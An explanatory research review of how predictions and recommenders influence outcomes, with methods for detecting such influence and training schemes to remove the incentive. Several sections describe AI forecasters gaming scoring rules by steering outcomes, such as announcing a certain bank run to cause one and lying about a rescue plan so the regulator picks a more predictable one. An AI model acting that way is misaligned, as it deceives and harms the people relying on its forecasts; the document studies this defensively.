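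The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75%, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, night-time use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign corrected the recommender's underestimate of users' interest in celebrities without changing the users' tastes. After the campaign, the recommender suggested more videos from categories that celebrity fans already watched. Users also became more likely to play the videos it recommended, but this increase was not concentrated in those categories. It probably would have been if the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities.

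The evidence for this is indirect. Game videos' share of recommendations rose by 3.9% in the campaign week, compared with 1.5% for celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues also can't fully rule out that the reminders strengthened users' attachment to the app as a whole.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, provides better evidence that a feed changed people's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. It did not significantly affect which party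 they identified with.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed afterwards. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in how easily a feed could change their minds.

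By contrast, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports limited effects on attitudes in experiments on a purpose-built site resembling YouTube. The researchers randomly gave people slanted or balanced recommendations and surveyed their attitudes about a week before and immediately after. A short visit to an unfamiliar site might well affect attitudes less than seven weeks on a feed people already use.

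### What could serve as a control outcome

The results from X show that a feed can affect what people think about a war, so behaviour off the platform may not be a safe control. Something a feed can't affect, such as a user's blood type, has too little in common with their clicks to be useful. The choices people made before they first saw the recommendations are a much better control, because they depend on many of the same tastes as their clicks. They play the same role as deaths before the influenza season. In the week before the sleep campaign, for example, the two groups of users spent almost exactly the same amount of time on the app.

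Luo and colleagues also used two controls from the period of the campaign. The first was people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and so could not receive the boost. In this group, treated and untreated users behaved alike. The second was time spent on live streams, which the campaign's changes to the video ranking did not cover. That time didn't change significantly either.

Live streams are a less secure control, because someone who watches more short videos may have less time for live streams, or may stay on the app longer and watch more of both. The check is also imprecise. The published standard errors imply that live-stream viewing rose by at most about 1.1%, but they are calculated as if a user's eight days of viewing were independent. In the worst case, where each user watches the same amount every day, the limit would be 2.9%, slightly more than the 2.7% rise in short-video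 viewing, though the main effects would still be significant.

Items that the recommender never shows are another candidate control, since users can still find some of them by searching, and those searches depend on the same tastes as clicks. But recommendations can easily affect searches, because a user who discovers a singer in the feed may search for the singer's other songs. Feeds also have limited space, so promoting one kind of video displaces others. During the sleep campaign, music's share of recommendations fell by 1.3%. And the recommender usually leaves out items because it expects few clicks on them, so they are not a fair comparison unless the platform chooses which items to leave out at random, much as one fashion shop has placed products at random.

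Holding out a random group of users from personalisation deals best with shared causes, because the two groups start with similar tastes. The main difficulty is that effects can spread between the groups. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives an example in which a new algorithm promotes recent posts to one group. The control group also starts reading more of them, although its algorithm hasn't changed, because both algorithms learn from the same data. If recent posts' share of reading rises by ten percentage points in the first group and three in the second, the experiment will show an effect of only seven points.

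Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this problem symbiosis bias and found it in a large test of a global recommender. They simulated three remedies: assigning whole clusters of users to an algorithm, training each algorithm only on its own users' data, and dividing both the users and the items between the algorithms. Each reduced the bias but had drawbacks; separating the data, for example, leaves each algorithm with less to learn from. None stops users from hearing about posts from friends in the other group.

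The held-out group also needs some other feed, which may have effects of its own. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment in which random preferences replaced users' estimated ones. These users saw less popular posts than the control group did, so a difference between the groups could be due to popularity as well as personalisation. A chronological feed depends on which accounts people follow, and on X the algorithm had already affected whom they followed. The holdout should therefore begin when a user joins the platform.

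### Telling learning from influence

A recommender may become more accurate only because it has seen more of each user's choices. Suppose every user chooses between a cookery video and a gaming video, and picks their favourite kind 70% of the time. A new recommender that forecasts 50% for both videos has a Brier score of 0.25. Once it has learned each user's favourite, it forecasts 70% for it and scores 0.21. If the score later improves to 0.16, users may have started picking their favourite 80% of the time.

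The tester could check this by giving a random group of users a random feed and occasionally asking everyone to choose between the same two videos. The final version of the recommender then forecasts these choices for both groups. It also forecasts choices from the first month, which the developer kept out of its training data.

| Explanation | Final forecast | Score on month 1 choices | Score in month 6, random feed | Score in month 6, personalised feed |
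|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recommender learned stable tastes | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tastes changed for other reasons | 80% | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Recommendations changed tastes | 80% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Poor scores on the old choices show that tastes have changed, but only a comparison with the random-feed group can show whether the recommendations changed them. Everyone should also choose between the same two videos, because people who see more gaming videos will click on more of them even if their tastes stay the same.

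*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar measurement to limit influence. It compares users' preferences under a recommender with the preferences they would have had under a baseline policy, and limits both the total difference over time and the change in any one step. If nobody can observe the preferences directly, the comparison can use people's choices in a fixed situation. The result depends on the baseline, and the right baseline, according to the paper, varies with culture and a person's stage of development. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, who wanted recommenders to estimate how they change users' preferences and avoid undesirable changes.

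*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) sets out a theory in which people discover their tastes from what they consume. Sufficiently varied experience teaches them what they like, while a narrow range of similar items can leave them mistaken. A user who discovers a lasting love of gaming videos and one misled by a narrow feed could both end up in the last row of the table. The recommender influenced both users, but the first may be glad of it.

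Asking users what they want may help distinguish these cases. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports on an audit of Twitter in which 806 users said whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones the platform had selected. But if a feed has changed users' tastes, it may also have changed their answers.

Accuracy can also improve because unpredictable users leave, as they could in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. Suppose half of a platform's users pick their favourite kind of video 80% of the time and the other half 60%. Accurate forecasts score 0.16 for the first half and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. If the second half leaves, the overall score improves from 0.20 to 0.16 although nobody's taste has changed. The tester should therefore list the users at the start and keep offering all of them the same choices, even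 those who stop using the platform.

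## Randomly assigned predictions: a direct test of influence

Showing some users a random feed can reveal whether recommendations changed people's tastes. A tester can apply the same idea to any forecaster by choosing the predictions at random and checking whether the outcomes tend to match them. If a coin toss decides which companies get a prediction of "default", and those companies then default more often than the others, the difference must be due to either the prediction or chance.

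Brandon Gower-Winter and Georg Krempl of Utrecht University set out this method in July 2026 in *Actions Have Consequences*. They call it Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, or OPAB, after the "A/B tests" in which technology companies show two random groups of users different versions of a product. It works on yes-or-no predictions:

1. For each case, toss a fair coin to choose a prediction of "yes" or "no".
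2. Give people that prediction, and wait for the outcome.
3. Count the "yes" and "no" outcomes in each of the two groups.
4. Check whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain, using a chi-squared test, or Fisher's exact test if one of the counts is zero. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as a detection.

### Why a model's own predictions are not enough

Predictions need to be assigned by coin flip because a model's own predictions can correlate with outcomes without influencing them. Suppose an advisor predicts whether tomorrow's high will pass 20°C in 1,000 cities. It predicts "yes" for 500 cities, and 450 of them pass 20°C. It predicts "no" for the other 500, and only 50 pass. A chi-squared test would find a very large difference between the groups, even though the forecasts had no effect on the temperatures.

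The advisor put warm cities in one group and cool cities in the other, as a good forecaster should. Gower-Winter and Krempl note that classifiers are trained to make the two groups as different as possible, so this comparison will often raise a false alarm. If a coin toss had assigned the cities to groups, each group would contain about 250 warm cities and the test would usually find no difference.

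### How many predictions the test needs

Let a be the rate at which the event happens after a prediction of "no", and b the rate after a prediction of "yes". Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that each group needs at least

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases. If the rates are 0.50 and 0.55, the top of the fraction is 2.10 − 1.1025 = 0.9975 and the bottom is 0.005. Their ratio is 199.5, and multiplying by 3.841 gives about 766 cases per group.

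A group size of 766 cases is too small for a reliable test. The chi-squared statistic must reach 3.841 to be significant at the 5% level, and the formula gives the group size at which it would exactly reach that value if both events happened at their expected rates. Luck will push the statistic below 3.841 about half the time, and the tester would then miss the influence. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester needs about twice as many cases per group.

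| Rate after "no" | Rate after "yes" | Cases per group by the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 46 | 93 |
| 50% | 55% | 766 | 1,565 |
| 50% | 51% | 19,200 | 39,200 |
| 0.50% | 0.55% | 160,000 | 328,000 |

The test needs many more cases when the event is rare. In both the second and fourth rows, a prediction of "yes" makes the event a tenth more likely, but the rare event requires about 210 times as many cases.

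Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for influence too small to detect with the number of cases available. They suggest that if a test large enough to detect the influence would be too expensive or unethical, using a predictive model there may be wrong unless another method can detect it.

A prediction may matter only when it contradicts what would otherwise have happened. Suppose half the cases are heading for "yes" and half for "no", and a prediction of the opposite outcome comes true 10% of the time. Then 55% of the cases with a "yes" prediction end in "yes", compared with 45% of those with a "no" prediction, and the formula gives 192 cases per group.

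In simulations of this kind of influence, OPAB was more consistent than an earlier method by Adam and colleagues and used a tenth of the data. The earlier method watches for changes in a working model's true positive rate (the share of real "yes" cases it identifies). An accurate model makes few wrong predictions, so influence that works only through wrong predictions rarely shows up in its record. A coin flip is wrong half the time, which gives that influence more chances to appear. Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild the earlier method from a written description, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to it.

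Like the trial with sealed forecasts, OPAB can miss influence that makes an event more likely in some cases and less likely in others. The tester could analyse groups such as small and large banks separately, but would have to think of the distinction first.

### The test on a fashion shop's records

Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset made for studying this kind of influence, so they adapted one from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop. The shop collected the data over seven days in November 2019 (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020, *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*). For some visits, it chose at random which items to recommend and in which of three positions to show them. The random part of the data has 452,949 records for men's items and 864,585 for women's, and users clicked about 0.5% of the time in both.

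Gower-Winter and Krempl dropped the centre position and treated "left" and "right" as the two predictions and a click as the outcome. They found a significant difference between the positions for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87).

The effect on men's items was negligible in size, with a phi coefficient (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1 here) of 0.004. At a click rate of 0.51%, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.06 percentage points, such as 0.48% in one group and 0.54% in the other. When Gower-Winter and Krempl repeatedly drew random samples from the men's data, the test detected the effect in 52% of samples of 100,000 and 9% of samples of 10,000. The formula gives a similar result, since rates of 0.48% and 0.54% require about 108,000 cases per group for an even chance of detection.

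Sampling equal numbers of clicks and non-clicks raised the detection rate for men's items from 5% to 23% at a sample size of 1,000. Balancing reduces the amount of data to analyze but not the number of items the shop has to show. A balanced sample of 1,000 contains 500 clicks, and the shop has to show nearly 100,000 items to collect that many.

The results are also weak evidence that position matters for men's items but not for women's. By a rough calculation, the two effects differ by about two standard errors, which is borderline. The calculation also treats the records as independent, although one user may account for several.

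Nobody in this study saw a forecast. An item's position stands in for a prediction because a recommender normally puts the items it rates highest where people will notice them. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm, and shows that the effect of position gives a lower limit on it. The ZOZOTOWN data are therefore evidence about the shop's power over clicks, but not about whether people make a forecast come true because they believe it.

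### CheckerBoard detection

A prediction can also affect which cases come next. If a lender approves people who run food trucks, for example, more of them may apply. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, presented a method for detecting this at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It is the CB-PDD method that Fybish and Susnjak list, and the letters CB stand for CheckerBoard. For a lender, it would work like this:

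1. Divide applicants into two bands by a single feature, such as income. Predict "will repay" for everyone in one band and "won't repay" for everyone in the other, whatever the evidence suggests.
2. After a fixed number of applicants, called a trial, swap the predictions. On a chart of income against time, the predictions form a checkerboard.
3. Compare the first 100 applicants in each trial with the last 100. For each prediction, calculate how much the share of correct predictions changed and how much the share of incorrect ones changed.
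4. After many trials, use a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in the other, to compare the two sets of changes.

Suppose 50 of the first 100 applicants in a trial get the prediction "will repay", and 25 of them repay. Of the last 100, 50 get this prediction and 30 of them repay. The share of these predictions that were correct has risen from 50% to 60%, which could be due to luck or rising incomes in the area. But if the share keeps rising in whichever band currently has the "will repay" label, good borrowers are probably responding to the label.

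Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Longer trials made detection more likely, because they gave the feedback more time to build up. In simulations without influence, the method raised a false alarm between 0% and 20% of the time, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues call these results promising, but 20% is high for a test with a 1% significance threshold.

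Changes not caused by the predictions usually did little harm to the test, unless sudden ones happened more than once per trial. A gradual change can also distort the result. If a group of applicants moves from one income band to the other in the middle of a trial, their arrival may look like a response to the predictions or hide a real response.

The method works poorly once the system has settled. In some simulations, an ordinary model made part of the predictions, always predicting "yes" above a fixed threshold. Detection became noticeably worse even when this model handled only a quarter of the cases. The model soon attracted as many of the favoured cases as it could, and then the mix of cases stopped changing, which left little to detect. The retrained radiotherapy model had a similar problem because its forecasts matched a world it had already changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest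 using only the checkerboard at first and then gradually handing over to the model. OPAB doesn't depend on change over time, so it could still work in a settled system if people reacted to the random predictions as they did to the model's.

One standard tool for detecting changes in data, which checks for rising errors, failed in every simulation because self-fulfilling predictions don't necessarily raise the error rate, and here they sometimes lowered it. Another, which checks for changes in the incoming cases, often did better than CheckerBoard when the threshold model was making the predictions. But it detects changes from any cause, so it can't show whether the model was responsible.

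The extended version of *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains why the researchers chose three real datasets, to which they added simulated influence. One covered credit card fraud, where missing some frauds could encourage others. CheckerBoard failed completely on this dataset because only 0.172% of the transactions were fraudulent. It worked almost perfectly on the other two, which covered loans and drinking water, except when the influence was very weak. Nobody has yet tested CheckerBoard on influence that arose outside a simulation.

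### Changing the forecasts only slightly

OPAB and CheckerBoard both replace real predictions with arbitrary ones. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed a milder experiment, which adds a little random noise to each prediction to test whether a search engine's predictions today affect its predictions tomorrow. For example, if a model rates a page as news, the search engine may feature it. The page then gets more clicks, which makes the model more confident that it is news. Because the noise is random, it can be related to tomorrow's prediction only if today's prediction affected tomorrow's.

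The researchers tried this on a real classifier's records, to which they had added feedback. The typical noise was 0.1 in log-odds, which moves a forecast of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback from roughly 50,000 records. The tester doesn't need to know how the feedback works, which is useful when many models in a company feed into one another.

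Smaller changes to the forecast require more data. Suppose that raising an advisor's forecast by ten percentage points raises the chance of the event by five, and that the event would happen half the time after a forecast of 50%. If the advisor announces 20% or 80% at random, the event will happen 35% or 65% of the time, and the tester needs about 43 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the influence. If it announces 45% or 55%, the rates will be 47.5% and 52.5%, and the tester needs about 1,570 questions in each group. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the same trade-off, in which adding more noise to the predictions makes feedback easier to measure but makes the published predictions worse.

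### Learning from recorded predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identified three situations in which a tester can estimate influence without an experiment. They also proved that this is generally impossible when each prediction is a fixed function of the facts.

Sometimes the predictions already contain randomness, for example because a company added noise to protect people's privacy. The tester can then compare people with the same recorded facts who happened to get different predictions. This comparison supports conclusions only about predictions that those people had some chance of getting.

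A prediction's effect on an outcome can be estimated if the prediction depends on a fact in a more complicated way than the outcome directly does. Suppose a prediction is x + x², where x is some fact about a person, and the outcome is 2.5x + 0.5x². If the fact's direct effect is proportional to x, the x² part must have come through the prediction, so the prediction has an effect of 0.5 and the fact has a direct effect of 2. But if x² also affects the outcome directly, the prediction might have no effect and the data would look the same. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how the fact would affect the outcome without the prediction.

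An advisor might round its forecasts to the nearest 10%, so that an estimate of 64.9% becomes 60% and one of 65.1% becomes 70%. The underlying cases are almost identical, so a jump in outcomes at 65% would be a sign of influence. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It measures the effect near the jump, and extending the result to other forecasts requires assuming that the prediction's effect simply adds to the effect of the facts.

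Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census data with simulated influence. When none of the three conditions held, including the predictions in the analysis made the results worse, because the fitted model also attributed the effects of the facts to the predictions. Including them worked well if any one of the conditions held, and with 200,000 records even a little noise was enough. Companies would have to record each prediction, and few public datasets include such records. The analysis also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, so it could not handle a bank run that spreads.

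*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses sudden events instead. Suppose the price of Bitcoin rises and many people start watching videos about it. A video platform responds by recommending more of them, and its recommendations take a while to return to normal. Two users who watch the same amount this week may then get different recommendations because they watched different amounts last week. An auditor can compare what they watch next week.

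Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two successive periods are enough for this, while one shock generally isn't. The method works even if the platform's recommendations follow a fixed rule, but it assumes that last week's viewing affects next week's only through what has happened since. A long-standing interest in Bitcoin would break this assumption unless each week's data included a measure of it.

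### The ethics of random forecasts

A yes-or-no prediction chosen by a fair coin is wrong half the time, unless people's reactions make it come true. A test with 1,565 cases in each group would therefore produce about 1,500 false predictions. This does little harm when the prediction is the position of a shirt on a web page. In a hospital, a false prediction that a patient will die could lead doctors to withhold a treatment that would have saved them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that random credit predictions would mean random interest rates, which the rules for lenders don't currently allow.

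If everyone sees the same election forecast, the tester has to randomise whole elections, and 3,130 false or arbitrary forecasts might change who governs in many places. Showing different forecasts to individual voters, as in the experiments on turnout by Westwood and colleagues, requires far fewer elections. But it measures how each person responds, not whether the forecast changes the result.

Telling people beforehand that some predictions are random would be more honest, but it would also give them a good reason to ignore the predictions, so the test would probably underestimate the influence of an advisor they trust. Telling them afterwards would be too late for a patient who had missed a treatment because of a random prediction.

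Sealing some honest forecasts at random avoids giving anyone a false one, though it can still deprive people of useful information. The tester could instead take questions on which two good models disagree and publish one of the two forecasts at random. If one model gives a company a 30% risk of default and the other gives it 45%, the tester can publish either number without lying. This test would measure influence only on questions where the models disagree, and it would need more questions than a test that used extreme forecasts.

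### Compared with control outcomes

Control outcomes are much easier to use than a randomised test. Anyone can compare an advisor's published forecasts about temperatures and elections, whereas a randomised test needs the cooperation of whoever runs the advisor. Cheng and colleagues point out that outside investigators often can't experiment on a platform. Comparing published forecasts also harms nobody, because it doesn't change them.

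More data can't remove the error caused by a poor control. In a randomised test, four times as many cases halve the error. A randomised test is therefore the better way to find a small effect, provided there are enough cases and the people affected by one prediction don't affect the outcomes of other predictions. Control outcomes can still be used to check how the test ran, as in the trial with sealed forecasts.

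Neither method can show that an advisor is steering. In OPAB the coin chooses the predictions, so the advisor cannot steer during the test. The test measures how much the advisor's predictions could influence outcomes. This matters because an advisor without influence has nothing to gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues prove a version of this for firms. The less performative power a firm has, the less it can improve its accuracy by changing people's behaviour instead of fitting its model to existing data. But a tester who tries only two predictions learns only a lower limit on the advisor's influence, since some other prediction might have a larger effect.

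An appendix to *Actions Have Consequences* describes a model that learns how outcomes depend on its predictions, then uses a rule to choose which prediction to give. Suppose startups succeed 60% of the time when the model predicts success and 30% of the time when it predicts failure. Under a rule that maximises accuracy, the model will always predict failure, because that prediction is right 70% of the time. Under a rule that maximises successes, it will always predict success, which is right only 60% of the time. A randomised test would find the same two success rates under either rule, so a tester could tell the rules apart only by looking at the predictions the model makes when they are not randomly assigned.

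## AI forecasters: incentives to steer and the records that exist

An AI forecaster may learn to favour accuracy or to favour some outcome, depending on what its training rewards. This matters in practice because AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, and people bet money on their predictions.

### How good AI forecasters are, and who uses them

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name and compared people with language models on 200 questions. The median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.096. The public scored 0.121 and the best model 0.122.

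The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. On a preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions ranked above them on "dataset" questions, which a computer generates from series such as share prices and temperatures. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions from them in autumn 2026.

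Results from live tournaments are similar. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten the same month, reports that people took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup and a system from the startup Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, a Preseen system ranked 40th. Each cup has about fifty questions, so luck affects the rankings a great deal.

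ForecastBench supplies the current market price with each market question, so the main dispute is over what the market scores measure. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts were identical to them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it competes with these systems, but the figures come from the benchmark's own team. *The copier line* compares 527 entries with the prices and finds that 442 did worse and that none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, reliably did better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system matched the market in that test, but its explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market data.

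Some people already trade on AI forecasts. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. The Kalshi trader said he couldn't repeat this because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. If so, its bets must have moved prices. A forecast is therefore no longer sealed once its owner trades on it, because prices can pass information about it to people who have never heard of the AI.

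Other people ask AI forecasters directly. Alexander paid $8 for a five-minute forecast from the company FutureSearch. He also asked two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his movement was spending money to bring about. The forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He kept supporting the effort, but if the low forecasts had persuaded enough donors to give up, they would have helped prevent the treaty.

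### When an honest scoring rule rewards exaggeration

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what it believes. The Brier score has this property as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the property fails when the forecast affects the outcome. They call a forecast self-consistent if it matches the outcome's probability after the forecast is made. For every strictly proper rule, the outcome's probability can depend on the forecast in such a way that the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even though exactly one self-consistent forecast exists.

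Suppose an advisor forecasts whether a company will raise money this year, and investors read the forecast. The reaction function is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so the only self-consistent forecast is 60%. The expected Brier score has two parts:

expected score = f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is once people have read the forecast, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the truth.

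| Forecast | True chance after publication | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The advisor gets its best score by announcing that the company is certain to succeed. The forecast is false, but it makes success more likely, and the gain in predictability outweighs the loss of accuracy.

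The incentive to steer shrinks quickly as the forecast's influence weakens. If f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, the self-consistent forecast is still 60%, but the best-scoring one is 65%, which improves the expected score by only about 0.001. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most the steepest slope of the reaction function times the forecast's distance from 50%. Here that limit is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between the 65% forecast and the true probability of 61.25%.

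The paper's main example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts the chance of a bank run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that announcing any of them produces the risk it states. By the paper's formula, a forecast of 100% would raise the risk to about 95%, giving an expected score of 0.054 (lower is better). A forecast of 10% would score 0.09, and the best low forecast, roughly 3%, would score about 0.078. An AI that chose its forecast by expected score would therefore announce that a run was certain and probably cause one, although a forecast of 10% would have been accurate and left the bank fairly safe.

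A different scoring rule can help, but only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules are impractical because they must penalise the same mistake enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They also favour either the highest or the lowest forecast when several are self-consistent. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

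The advisor in the table would exaggerate about companies, where events it called certain would happen 80% of the time, but it would have no reason to exaggerate about tomorrow's temperature. A leaderboard based on Brier scores would still rank it above an honest advisor. So besides Brier scores, a tester should compare calibration on influenceable outcomes with calibration on controls. A difference isn't conclusive, since an advisor might be overconfident about companies only because it understands weather better.

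### How training could create the incentive

A model that learns only from past events isn't directly rewarded for influencing events, because its predictions in training can't change what happened. If developers retrain it on new outcomes that its forecasts did affect, but treat those outcomes as fixed in each round, the forecasts tend to settle on a self-consistent value. In the bank example, a model that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer because the result depends on the starting point and isn't selected to serve a goal, but the bank is still likely to fail if the model starts at 70%.

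Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four routes by which the incentive could still arise:

- The model searches among possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, because its developers built it to search or because it learned to.
- Something other than ordinary training selects models by their results, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
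- A model trained on historical data generalises in an unwanted way once it is in use and knows that its forecasts can affect events.
- Developers create powerful models by some method that doesn't rely on gradient-based updates at all.

The second route requires the least of the model. Population-based training was enough on the simulated news site, and commercial competition could do the same without any unusual training method. If clients hire whichever advisor has the lowest Brier score, they will prefer the advisor in the table that announces 100% (0.20) to an honest rival (0.24), even if they don't know that the score depends on influence.

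The third route is harder to assess because the model would have to pursue a good score as a goal of its own, and training on historical data doesn't distinguish such a model from one that only predicts.

### Scoring only unread forecasts

The training method that Armstrong and O'Rourke tried on 26 fictional companies removes the AI's reward for influencing outcomes. Each time the AI answers a question, a random draw determines whether anyone will see the answer. In a small share of cases nobody does, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. In all other cases the AI receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. Because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, its best strategy is to forecast what would happen in that case.

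Armstrong and O'Rourke point out two practical conditions. First, the outcome must still be measurable when the answer stays hidden, so the AI can usefully answer "Will this treatment work?" only if somebody will test the treatment anyway. Second, when an answer is hidden, nobody may put the same question to another AI, because the first AI would then have to predict a world in which people had read the other one's answer. This second condition is hard to meet when millions of people can ask several similar systems.

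Heitzig has a more basic objection to forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them. Anyone reading such a forecast knows that somebody has read it, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast describes the wrong world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives a reason to want these forecasts anyway, which is that people who ask about future risks hope to prevent what is predicted. That reason applies to a regulator who can rescue a bank and needs to know what would happen without a warning. Heitzig's objection applies to a depositor who can't rescue the bank and needs to know what will happen now that everyone has seen the warning.

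As in the worked trial, an advisor trained this way should be calibrated on influenceable outcomes when its forecasts are sealed, but not when they are published. If the published forecasts are better calibrated, the tester should check whether training accidentally rewarded some forecasts that people had read.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the AI's own model of the world. Nobody has to go without a forecast, but no answers are really hidden, so a tester would have to hide some to have cases to check the forecasts against.

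### Making forecasters compete

Hudson considers forecasts that help someone choose between actions. Suppose a regulator has two plans for rescuing a bank, which would survive with a probability of 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B. An honest advisor says so, the regulator picks A, and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the advisor falsely gives A a 20% chance, the regulator picks B. The advisor's forecast for B is correct and scores about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries plan A. (Hudson's version, which comes from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, uses a logarithmic score, with the same result.)

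Hudson proposes scoring two or more advisors against each other, so that each gains only by being more accurate than its rivals. Steering the regulator toward the more predictable plan improves every advisor's score equally, so none of them gains from it. Suppose one advisor falsely gives plan A a 20% chance, the other honestly gives it 50%, and the regulator uses the more hopeful forecast for each plan. The regulator picks A, and the dishonest advisor's expected score is 0.34, which is worse than the honest advisor's 0.25. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the regulator chooses the better plan and gets honest forecasts about it, and that only this kind of zero-sum scoring makes that possible.

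The basic proof assumes that all the advisors know the true probabilities and that forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of plan, so it wouldn't cover a case where depositors read the forecasts and panic. Forecasts about the plan not taken are not scored and may be somewhat wrong. In a toy environment, models with this training did not learn to manipulate the choice. The training also made models that had already learned to manipulate it unlearn this faster and more completely than removing the reward for manipulation did.

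Hudson's training scores would be a poor way to detect influence because they measure each advisor's lead over the others. Anything that makes events more predictable for all the advisors cancels out, as it does when a tester compares an advisor with a human crowd. The tester should also keep each advisor's ordinary Brier scores. If these were much better on published rescue forecasts than on sealed ones, with no such gap on control outcomes, the tester should suspect that the advisors were influencing outcomes in a way the competition didn't prevent.

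### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues want to remove the reward from the whole development process. In their "consequence-invariant training", every update depends on a fixed dataset and a prior. Developers may not reward a model for the effects of its forecasts or choose between versions by how well they did after release. This rules out the commercial selection described above, at least within a single company.

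Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous model is then unlikely to appear by accident. They expect only a tiny fraction of the models with a given level of error to be dangerous, because serious harm would take many false forecasts that all fit together. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous model is at most this fraction multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. For example, if the fraction were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. The real numbers are unknown, and the case that they are small rests on argument. The result doesn't apply to harm that a single bad forecast could do, such as starting a bank run.

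Forecasts' influence can still enter more slowly, through retraining, because Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed effects of forecasts to the dataset for the next training run. The radiotherapy model's harmful forecasts became calibrated this way. When several forecasts are self-consistent, a separate program chooses among them by explicit rules. It might pick 10% for the bank because that is safest. This is still steering, since the program chooses the forecast for its effect, but people can audit the rules.

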